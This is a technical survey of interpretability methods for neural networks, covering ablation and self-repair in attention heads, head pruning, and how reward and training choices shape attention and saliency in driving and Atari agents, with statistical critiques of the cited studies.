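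The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else. The correlation with this reference ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

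Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely, since every possible constant may convey some information to the later layers. Like mean ablation, it also makes a head look unimportant if the head does the same useful thing on every input in the dataset, such as indicating that a name comes next, because the constant can do it too. A broader dataset would reveal the head's role.

### Self-repair

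Later layers can still compensate for the loss when a better replacement is used. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a particular player plays. They removed one layer at a time by resample ablation and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer.

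Removing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for self-repair, though earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

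Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair after the loss of single heads, using a million tokens of ordinary training text. They defined a head's direct effect as the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside any influence on later layers. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the score and the change in the direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

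If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of this self-repair is a by-product of the normalisation described above. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Another part comes from erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the score falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

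Because of self-repair, finding that a head's removal has no effect is only weak evidence that the head is unimportant. The head may contribute nothing, or it may supply the answer in the intact model, with a backup taking over only after its removal. This matters for the explanation claim, which is about what happened in the intact run. McGrath and colleagues go further and suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

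An experimenter can separate these cases by removing the head while holding all later components at their original values, which measures the head's direct effect, or by removing the head together with its suspected backups. Self-repair is usually partial, so ablation still gives some information. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so these will often rank near the top even when ablation greatly underestimates their effect. Borderline components are most likely to be misranked.

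### How many heads a model can lose

Early studies of transformers found that many attention heads were dispensable. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, one at a time. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations, and the full model scored 36.05. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose.

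When Michel and colleagues removed several heads together, the loss in performance differed from the sum of the losses from removing each head alone. They could remove about 20% of heads from the translation model, and 40% from BERT, before performance dropped noticeably. Most layers worked with a single head, but reducing the last encoder-decoder attention layer to one head lowered the BLEU score by at least 13.5 points. Removing heads one at a time would not have shown how much that layer depends on having several.

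Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. They chose the heads by learning a gate for each one, with a penalty for gates that stayed open. Heads with a recognisable linguistic role were removed last. The proportion removed was much higher than in Michel and colleagues' work, which is consistent with their finding that encoder self-attention tolerated far more pruning than the links between encoder and decoder.

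*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests a theoretical reason why transformers may have spare heads. In its simplified model, the number of removable heads is close to the total number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data. A model with eight heads trained on data with three features could thus lose about five heads. The number of features in real text is unknown, so this result can't be used to predict how many heads a language model can spare.

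A head that can be removed with little effect on one dataset may still matter on another. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that the effects of heads depend on context. Michel and colleagues found a correlation above 0.5 between the effects of removing heads on two datasets, which still allows many exceptions.

How well a model tolerates pruning also depends on how long it has trained. Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning on a smaller translation model after each pass through the training data. When they pruned after the first or second pass, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of heads and keep 85–90% of the score. If one model tolerates pruning better than another, the reason may therefore be longer training rather than a different objective or reward.

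### Comparing chosen heads with random ones

For attention heads, the counterpart of a sham operation is to remove equal numbers of random heads, several times, and compare the effects.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used this control in a study of everyday reasoning. They gave people and language models short problems, such as whether a painting to the north of Ali is still to the north after Ali turns around. In gemma-4-12b, they identified content-sensitive heads, whose output affected the answer mainly when an irrelevant detail changed, such as "painting" to "mountain". They also identified abstraction-sensitive heads, whose output affected the answer mainly when the relation changed, such as "north" to "south".

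They then zeroed the top *k* heads of each kind and measured how closely the model's answers still followed human accuracy. For each *k*, they also zeroed *k* other heads chosen at random and averaged the results over five draws. Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the match with people far more than removing random heads did, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less. Without this random baseline, any drop after removing abstraction-sensitive heads could have looked like evidence that those heads help to produce human-like answers.

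Studdiford and Lupyan report that content-sensitive heads tend to lie in earlier layers, where more of the network depends on them. Drawing the random heads from the same layers would tighten the control by testing whether depth explains some of the difference. Five draws also give only a rough idea of how much the effect of removing random heads varies.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, removed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model copy what came next. They identified these heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B by their attention weights on repeated random sequences, then set all the weights of the chosen heads to zero. A head with no weight on any position outputs nothing, so this is a zero ablation of the whole head rather than a test of its attention alone.

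The model had to sort short sequences by whether they had a pattern, such as XHXH. Removing one induction head had little effect. Removing three or more lowered recall, the share of patterned sequences it labelled correctly, by about 76% on the letter tasks and by 53–63% on two tasks with words. Removing heads one at a time had therefore missed the large effect that a few of the model's 1,024 heads had together.

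Removing three heads improved the model's answers on letter sequences without a pattern. This could be a single dissociation, or the model could merely have become less likely to answer "pattern", which would give the same result. Doan and colleagues also noticed broken outputs after the ablation, so some errors may come from general damage rather than a lost ability to detect patterns. They compared neuron ablations with removals of random neurons, and a matching comparison for heads would help measure this damage.

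In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Hütten, Hölken and colleagues used random ablation as their main experiment. In each of three transformers that locate and label objects in photographs, they zeroed between 5% and 50% of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. They repeated each ablation with 100 random selections and reported the standard deviation, after checking how the spread changed with the number of selections.

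In DETR, the oldest of the three models, damaging half of the encoder's attention matrices lowered a score for locating objects from about 70 by 39 points. In DINO, the newest, 30% damage to the attention matrices of any single block had almost no effect. Hütten and colleagues conclude that knowledge in DINO is distributed across blocks. Their method can't isolate the role of attention weights, though, because it damages the values, which determine what the heads pass on, as well as the queries and keys, which determine the weights.

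Researchers found that removing a set of learned starting vectors from DINO's decoder slightly improved its performance, so they trained a new model with those vectors fixed at zero. It did about as well as the standard model. They concluded that the vectors help early in training and become irrelevant later, which they could not have shown by ablating only the finished model.

### Cutting the low-attention tail in a game-playing agent

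Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, tested attention in agents trained to play Atari games. Each agent was a recurrent network with four attention heads, not a transformer. Information from the screen could affect an action only by passing through these heads, whereas a transformer's residual stream lets information bypass a head.

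They wanted to know whether the agent relied on the bright areas of its attention maps or also gathered information from the many positions with small weights. They set every weight below a fraction *t* of the head's largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest:

$$\tilde A_j=\begin{cases}A_j & \text{if } A_j\ge t\,\max_i A_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad A'_j=\frac{\tilde A_j}{\sum_i \tilde A_i}$$

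With *t* = 0.1 and weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.04, the cut-off is 0.05. The last weight becomes zero, and the others become about 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17.

Mott and colleagues had their agent play each of four games 15 times with the cut and 15 times without it. With the cut, the agent scored 88% of its normal result in Breakout (±11), 89% in Ms. Pacman (±13), 116% in Seaquest (±29) and 98% in Space Invaders (±12). None of these scores clearly differs from 100%, although the data are also compatible with a 20% loss in Breakout.

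The edit by Mott and colleagues changes only the attention pattern, so it tests attention itself, and it suggests that these agents could play without the low-attention tail. Serrano and Smith instead tested whether the tail alone was enough, and found that text classifiers often kept their decision after losing the words with the highest weights. Both results can hold for the same model if the evidence is redundant.

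The result doesn't show which of the bright areas caused a given action. Earlier layers had also mixed information between neighbouring positions, so a dark area could still affect the agent through a bright one next to it.

In another test, Mott and colleagues added an extra fish to the picture in Seaquest. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. They took this as a sign that attention directly influences the agent's actions. However, the fish could have raised the attention weights and triggered the shot separately. The bottleneck makes this less likely, since the agent could learn of the fish only through its attention heads. Knocking out the attention weights on the fish would have been a more direct test.

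### What a report of an ablation must state

- whether the experimenter changed the head's output, its whole pattern or single links, and whether the remaining weights were rescaled
- the replacement value, and the dataset it came from
- the inputs and the measure of damage, including whether it compares predictions with the original model's or with correct answers
- which heads the experimenter removed together, and whether later layers and normalisation could respond
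- how many random heads served as a control, which layers they came from, how many draws there were and how much the results varied
- whether the model's outputs remained coherent after the ablation

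## Comparing agents trained on different rewards

Testing the training claim requires comparing agents trained on different rewards, which ablating a trained agent doesn't do. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attempted this comparison in simulated driving, measuring the attention weights of one network per reward. A study of the video game Pong used 50 networks for each version of the game, but it measured saliency maps instead of attention weights.

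### Three driving agents

The agents drive in a simulator that Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-Max*. The simulator replays traffic that the self-driving company Waymo recorded in San Francisco and Phoenix. Each drive lasts up to eight seconds, at ten steps per second. The agent controls the acceleration and steering of one car, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does.

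The reward of the *basic* agent only penalises serious failures. The *minimal* agent's reward adds an incentive to follow a planned route, and the *complete* agent's reward adds terms for comfort, speeding and time-to-collision (TTC):

$$\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{basic}}&=-[\text{collision}]-[\text{off road}]-[\text{red light}]\\
r_{\text{minimal}}&=r_{\text{basic}}-0.2\,[\text{off route}]+0.2\,[\text{progress}]\\
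r_{\text{complete}}&=r_{\text{minimal}}+0.2\,[\text{comfort}]-0.1\,[\text{speeding}]-0.2\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)
\end{aligned}$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The last term subtracts nothing when a collision is at least 1.5 seconds away, 0.1 when it is 0.75 seconds away, and 0.2 at the moment of impact. The plain and penalised agents in the running example are based on the minimal and complete agents, but the real agents' rewards differ by three terms instead of one.

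Charraut and colleagues supplied the basic and minimal agents. Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the complete agent with the same network design, training data and seed. Accuracy, the share of drives without a collision, a red-light violation or a departure from the road, was similar for the three rewards. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was 96.7% for the basic reward, 97.3% for the minimal one and 97.4% for the complete one.

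At every step, the network receives 280 tokens describing the agent's own car, up to eight nearby road users, 200 points of road geometry, five traffic lights and ten points along the planned route. In the first attention layer, 16 learned vectors supply the queries, and each distributes its attention over all 280 tokens. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged these weights over heads and the 16 vectors, then added them up within each category. They ran the minimal and complete agents on the same 50 drives, but the basic agent on only three of them.

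| Input | Tokens | Share if all weights were equal | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 10 | 3.6% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Road geometry | 200 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Other road users | 40 | 14.3% | – | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Own car and traffic lights | 30 | 10.7% | – | 19.6% | 25.9% |

The last row is 100% minus the sum of the other categories. For the basic agent, the last two rows total 29.7%.

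Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that the reward shapes how an agent distributes attention over its inputs, in a predictable and sensible way. They argue that an agent with no incentive to follow a route has no reason to monitor it, and that one penalized for near-collisions moves attention from the route to other vehicles. They suggest that engineers could use attention to check whether a reward taught an agent to monitor the right things, but they don't claim that the weights explain the agents' decisions.

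In the basic agent, the route's ten tokens get twice the share listed in the equal-weights column, although Benabdelouahad and colleagues call the route nearly irrelevant to that agent. Other road users get less than half of their equal-weights share even in the complete agent, though some of their 40 tokens may be empty when fewer than eight road users are nearby.

### Correlation within a drive

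The study also examines whether attention to other road users rises with danger. Its risk score is 1 minus a third of the time-to-collision in seconds, limited to between 0 and 1. A collision three or more seconds away scores 0, and one 0.9 seconds away scores 0.7.

When Benabdelouahad and colleagues pooled all 3,676 steps of the complete agent's drives, risk and attention had a rank correlation of only 0.088. Pooling can hide a relationship within drives when the drives differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. Suppose that on a quiet road, risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 while attention to other road users rises from 8% to 9% to 10%. On a busy road, risk rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 while attention rises from 3% to 4% to 5%. The rank correlation is 1 within each drive but −0.54 across all six steps.

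They therefore computed a separate correlation *ρ<sub>i</sub>* for each drive. They kept the 31 drives in which risk varied substantially (a standard deviation above 0.2) and averaged the correlations with Fisher's z-transform:

$$z_i=\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho_i)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho_i}{1-\rho_i},\qquad \bar\rho=\tanh\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\right)$$

The transform is useful because correlations can't exceed 1. An estimate near 0.9 has little room above it, so its sampling errors tend to be small, while estimates near 0 can vary widely in both directions. The transform stretches the ends of the scale so that errors have roughly the same size everywhere, with a variance of about 1/(*n<sub>i</sub>* − 3) for *n<sub>i</sub>* independent observations. Correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, for example, become 1.47, 0.55 and −0.20. Their mean is 0.61, which converts back to 0.54, compared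 with a plain average of 0.40.

The averaged correlation was 0.291, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.442. Attention to road geometry tended to fall as risk rose. More road users nearby could raise both risk and attention, but in a check that controlled for their number, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.262 to 0.247.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues describe the pooled figure as a 3.3-fold underestimate. Part of the difference may arise because the pooled figure includes 19 drives with little variation in risk, which the within-drive figure leaves out. Pooling only the 31 drives they kept would be an easy way to separate the effect of dropping drives from the effect of pooling. Their recommendation to correlate within drives is still sound, since pooling mixes changes during a drive with differences between roads.

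They also report that 81% of the individual correlations were statistically significant. That share is probably too high, because steps a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If risk and attention each had a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, 80 steps would contain about as much information as eight independent ones. A correlation would then have to exceed about 0.7, rather than 0.22, to be significant at the 5% level. The confidence interval for the average seems to avoid this problem, since its width is consistent with the spread between drives.

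This is evidence about what the complete agent's attention tracks, and it doesn't depend on comparing rewards. The other agents' attention tracked risk too. On the only drive for which the study reports correlations for all three agents, they were 0.77 for the complete agent, 0.77 for the minimal one and 0.99 for the basic one, which crashed halfway through. Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore regard the reaction to danger as a general result of training agents to avoid collisions. They think the time-to-collision penalty instead raises attention to other road users when nothing dangerous is happening.

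### The gap in calm traffic

The paper calls this higher level a *vigilance prior* and measures it at calm steps, where the risk score was below 0.2, meaning that any collision was more than 2.4 seconds away. Both agents had enough calm steps to compare in 26 drives. In 16 of these, the complete agent gave other road users more attention than the minimal agent did, by an average of 151%.

The average that Benabdelouahad and colleagues emphasise leaves out the ten drives in which the gap was absent or reversed, though they mention those drives as a caveat. Averaging only the positive differences always gives a positive number, even if the two agents don't differ overall. The count of 16 out of 26 is also unremarkable, since a fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 26 tosses about 16% of the time.

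Percentage changes also exaggerate gaps that start from a low level. In one drive, attention rose from 0.6% to 4.2%, which counts as +564%. In another, it rose by almost twice as many points, from 7.7% to 14.4%, but this counts as only +86%. Without the first drive, the average of 151% would fall to about 123%. The average difference in percentage points over all 26 drives would be more informative.

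Averaged over all 50 drives, the complete agent does give more attention to other road users, at 5.6% against 4.2%. But attention has a fixed total, and the complete agent gives 17.1 percentage points less to the route. If training had lowered only the scores of the route tokens, the other categories would have divided the freed attention in proportion to their old shares. Other road users would have risen from 4.2% to 5.3% and road geometry from 42.7% to 53.7%, close to the observed 5.6% and 52.1%. (This calculation is exact for one set of weights and approximate for averages like these.) Most of the extra attention to other road users could therefore be a side effect of reduced attention to the route.

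### Other explanations for the drop in route attention

The fall in route attention is much larger, from 33.5% to 16.4%. It doesn't fit the claim that attention to the route follows the navigation content of the reward, because the complete reward contains the same navigation terms as the minimal one. Perhaps route attention depends on how large the navigation terms are relative to the rest of the reward. This is a plausible but different hypothesis, and testing it would require agents whose navigation terms vary in size while the other terms stay the same.

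The penalty for leaving the route may also have differed between the agents. Charraut and colleagues, who supplied the minimal agent, give it as 0.6 in their navigation reward, whereas Benabdelouahad and colleagues give 0.2 for both agents. One of these figures may be a misprint. If each group is right about the agent it trained, the minimal agent's penalty was three times as large, which could explain its greater attention to the route even if the collision penalty had no effect.

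Even with identical navigation terms, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the collision penalty, because the complete reward also adds comfort and speeding terms. An agent that avoids speeding might well need different information about the route. To separate the effects, the engineers would have to add the terms one at a time.

A reward term may not have the effect its name suggests. Charraut and colleagues rewarded agents for driving comfortably, keeping a safe distance and driving near the speed limit. Those agents drove less comfortably than agents with simpler rewards. Only 35% of their drives counted as comfortable, compared with 57% for agents that received only the safety penalties. Charraut and colleagues think the incentive to drive fast outweighed the comfort term.

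The agents also end up in different traffic, because agents with nearly the same accuracy can drive very differently. In Charraut and colleagues' tests, agents trained with only safety penalties made 79% as much progress as the recorded human driver, while agents trained with the navigation reward made 165% as much. Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in calm traffic is not a controlled comparison of responses to identical stimuli, but their supplement describes the agents as using opposite strategies on "identical inputs".

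The agents' first step in each drive comes close to a controlled comparison. The simulator replays the human driver's movements for the first second, so both agents should receive the same scene when they take over. Benabdelouahad and colleagues say that the gap is already present at that step, and they illustrate it with three of the 16 drives that have a positive gap. Averaging the gap at that step over all 50 drives would remove most of the problem and take little extra work.

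The figure for the basic agent is the least reliable, because it comes from three drives with 157 steps in total, and the agent crashed in two of them. With a failure rate of about 3%, two or more failures in three drives would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. Either the three drives must be unusually hard, or the agent or its setup must differ from those in the tests that produced the accuracy figure. In both cases, 7.1% is a poor estimate of the agent's usual attention to the route.

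### Networks as the unit of analysis

All these comparisons rest on three trained networks, one for each reward. Only accuracy was averaged over three seeds. The attention analysis used a single seed, 42, for all three agents, so Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that only the reward could differ between them.

A shared seed gives the networks the same starting parameters, but training on different rewards changes those parameters differently. The agents then act differently and collect different experience, and chance events in that experience can shift attention one way or another. Even a trivial change to the reward might have led to a different attention pattern. The result may also hold only for these starting parameters.

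More drives can't make up for too few networks. Weighing 50 apples from one fertilised tree and 50 from one unfertilised tree gives a precise comparison of two trees, but says little about fertiliser. For attention, suppose that engineers train *m* networks with one reward and record each on *n* separate drives. The variance of their overall average is

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{drive}}}{m\,n}$$

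where *σ*<sub>seed</sub> is the standard deviation between networks and *σ*<sub>drive</sub> the standard deviation between drives of one network. If these are 5 and 10 percentage points, one network on 50 drives gives an average with a standard error of √(25 + 2), or 5.2 points. Five networks on ten drives each reduce it to √(5 + 2), or 2.6 points, with the same total number of drives. With a single network, it can never fall below 5 points, however many drives the engineers record.

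A permutation test shows how many networks a comparison needs. Suppose engineers train three networks with each reward, and all three minimal networks attend to the route more than any of the complete ones. If the reward had no effect, any three of the six networks would be equally likely to be the minimal ones. There are 20 ways to choose three networks from six. One puts the three highest values in the minimal group, and another puts the three lowest there. A two-sided test counts both, so the *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest value the test can give with three networks per reward.

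| Networks per reward | Ways to assign the labels | Lowest possible two-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With one network per reward, as in the driving study, the test can't provide evidence of an effect. Five per reward are enough for strong evidence if the two groups don't overlap. A *t*-test can give a p-value below 0.10 with six networks, but only by assuming that the networks' values follow a bell curve, and six values are too few to check that.

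Sharing seeds can be useful when there are several pairs of agents, since each pair then starts from the same parameters. The corresponding test flips the labels within each pair, and its minimum *p*-value for *m* pairs is 2/2<sup>m</sup>, or 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. Three trained networks per reward apparently exist already, because the accuracy figures come from them. Recording their attention would be a first step that takes little work, but it would not be enough to settle the question.

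Language researchers had the same problem with BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) presented a set of BERT models from repeated pretraining runs and recommended comparing training procedures by their average behaviour over seeds. It also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a resampling method that accounts for random variation from the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the limited number of test examples. Testing one model on more examples reduces only the variation from the limited test set.

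Variation between seeds can be small. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained agents on six Atari games with five seeds each. They made saliency maps by blurring small regions of the screen and measuring how much each network's internal values changed. For the same 100 images per game, maps from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.92.

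Guo and colleagues then varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values future reward compared with immediate reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, agents with a factor of 0.9 focused mainly on the ball. Agents with a factor of 0.9999 focused on the display of remaining lives, which matters only much later in the game. This supports the idea that the way training discounts future reward affects what a network responds to. But the figure of 0.92 applies to saliency maps of networks without attention heads and can't be transferred to attention weights. Even in Wiegreffe and Pinter's text classifiers, the stability of attention weights across seeds differed between tasks.

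### Three versions of Pong

The Pong study, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), avoids several of these problems. "Attention" here means a saliency map; the agents are convolutional networks with no attention weights. Beylier and colleagues used relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers to give each pixel a score. They added up the scores of the pixels in each object, such as a ball or a paddle, and averaged over 50 images to find each object's share.

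They built three versions of the game:

- In the single-ball version, the agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it misses the ball.
- The distractor version adds a second ball that earns and costs nothing.
- In the dual version, the agent also gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses.

Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each version and tested them all on the same images, so differences in what the agents had encountered couldn't affect the comparison. Agents trained on the distractor version had more saliency on the first ball, and those trained on the dual version had more on the second. This fits the rewards, since a hit on the second ball earns a point at once, while a hit on the first leads to one only if the opponent then misses.

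To compare the two groups, they calculated how different each pair of agents was and checked whether pairs from different versions differed more than pairs from the same version. Their statistic was 0.97, where 0 means the groups don't separate and 1 means they separate completely. The *p*-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with the 99 random relabellings they used. With 50 networks in each group, seed variation is no longer a plausible explanation for the separation.

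They also tested behaviour by making agents choose between two balls. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes this test in more detail. The balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent can hit only one. In the 2025 study, 20 agents from each version faced 100 such choices and mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Agents from the distractor version sometimes went for the worthless second ball, on which they also had some saliency. The preferences stayed the same when Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with the ball colours swapped.

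The comparison is flawed because the two versions differ in the second ball's movement as well as its reward. According to an appendix, the ball bounces off the opponent's paddle in the distractor version but passes through it in the dual version, which could affect how much an agent tracks it. Training agents with a second ball that passes through the opponent's paddle but earns nothing would show how much of the difference in tracking comes from the reward.

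The ball-choice test also doesn't establish the mediation claim. Training on the dual version gave agents both a preference for the second ball and more saliency on it, but one need not have caused the other. An experimenter could edit attention weights to test for a causal link, but can't do the same with a saliency map because it is only a measurement.

Saliency on an object doesn't show which information the agent takes from it, either. The opponent's paddle in these games always moves to the height of the first ball. An agent could therefore infer the ball's height from the paddle, and its saliency map would highlight the paddle even if the agent used it only for that purpose.

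The ball preferences also appeared with three other saliency methods, but each object's share of the saliency depended on the method. All three put more than 60% of the total saliency on the background and emphasised the agent's displayed score more than relevance propagation did. The differences between groups of agents are therefore more trustworthy than the share of any single object.

### Recolouring the bricks in Breakout

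An intervention gives stronger evidence that agents rely on what a saliency map highlights. Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

They then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score:

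$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{altered}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of −1 means the agent no longer scores at all, and 0 means its score is unchanged. During training, the value approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO agents. Changing the colour of a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so it is unlikely that they fail whenever the screen looks unfamiliar.

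The recolouring test confirmed a prediction that could have failed. But all the agents played for the same points, so the test compares learning algorithms rather than rewards. It supports the narrower conclusion that saliency on the bricks can indicate how much an agent depends on their appearance.

In a follow-up experiment, Beylier and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference by varying the size of the replay buffer, a memory of past moves from which DQN and QR-DQN learn repeatedly. With larger buffers, the bricks' share of saliency in DQN agents rose from about 25% to about 60%, and the agents became more sensitive to the bricks' colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, which suggests that the buffer is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained only three agents for each buffer size, but changing one part of training at a time and checking the effect on behaviour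 would also suit a comparison of rewards.

### Untested stories about saliency maps

Such tests used to be rare. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents. Of the 46 claims in those papers, 40 proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Nine claims relied on attention, and none of these had been tested.

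Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which creates images the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game, for example the position of a brick, and had the game render the new image.

When Atrey and colleagues tested a Breakout agent, the saliency on a tunnel through the bricks depended heavily on where the tunnel was. Saliency on the tunnel became weaker when they shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right. Bright tunnels on saliency maps are often taken as evidence that agents learn to aim at tunnels, but if that were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. This agent's saliency therefore couldn't be a general sign of aiming at tunnels.

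In saliency maps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, such as resetting it to zero at intervals or replacing it with random values. The agent performed worse by an amount that depended on the change, but the score's saliency over time was nearly the same as in the original game. The agent depended on the score to some extent, but the score's saliency barely indicated when changing it would hurt performance.

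The third story is the closest to the driving study. In the saliency maps, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on saliency.

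They conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. To make a hypothesis testable, they recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. Their experiments used gradient, masking and blurring methods on two games, so the results don't show that attention weights would fail the same tests.

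Benabdelouahad and colleagues' result on nearby traffic is stronger than the impression about Amidar, because they measured the correlation instead of judging it by eye. Their explanations of individual drives are more speculative. In five drives, attention to other road users rose with risk in the complete agent but fell in the minimal one, although one of the negative correlations was only −0.08. They suggest that the minimal agent was looking at the road to plan an escape, while the complete agent had learned to habitually watch other road users. They did not observe either agent's planning, and the two agents' cars were in different places. A direct test would be to pause a drive in the simulator, move another car closer, and record how both agents' attention weights change.

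## Language models before and after training

Engineers usually make a new language model by training an existing one further instead of starting from random parameters. Researchers can therefore compare the same network before and after that training. For example, head 5 of layer 10 in the later model developed from the same head in the earlier one, so they can measure how much its attention pattern changed. They can also insert part of one model's computation into the other, which comes closest to a direct test of the mediation claim.

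### How far a pattern moved

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, ran the same test inputs through models before and after fine-tuning. They measured the change in each head with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one position in one input, this is

$$D=\sum_j p_j\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the weight the position gives to position *j* before fine-tuning, and *q<sub>j</sub>* is the weight afterwards. Li and colleagues averaged this over all positions and inputs to get one figure for each head. The result is 0 if no weight changed and has no upper limit.

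In an earlier example, raising one score from 2 to 3 changed a position's weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.10, and with values of 10, 20 and 30 the head's output falls from 14.2 to 12.0. In another example, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 gave later layers the same output as weights of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15, but their divergence is 0.20, twice as large as in the first example.

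Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B) on six datasets. Two datasets were for classifying reviews as positive or negative, two for answering questions about a passage, and two for translating English sentences into French. Attention changed more in some layers than in others, and this pattern varied with the model and the task.

Attention also changed much more in some models than in others. The average divergence per layer was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but stayed below about 1 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller changes because they already have richer features. But the 7B model was also trained for fewer passes through the data, and it belongs to an older family. The high values are surprising, because a divergence of 7 means that where the earlier model put its attention, its weights were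 typically about 1,100 times the later model's. The calculation is worth checking before relying on the absolute numbers.

### Whether the attention that changes most matters most

To find out which parts of the fine-tuned models mattered, Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching. An edge is the route by which one component's output reaches the input of a later component. The method estimates how much the answer would suffer if that route carried information from a corrupted input *x′*, in which a mask token replaces the words that matter for the answer:

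$$S_{u\to v}=\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl\langle \nabla_{a_v}L(x),\;a_v(x)-a_v(x')\bigr\rangle\Bigr|$$

*L* is the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong one, and *a<sub>v</sub>* is the input to the receiving component *v*. The difference in brackets includes only the change that comes from the sending component *u*. If the margin rises by 2 for each unit of input, and the corruption lowers that input by 0.3, the edge's score is 0.6.

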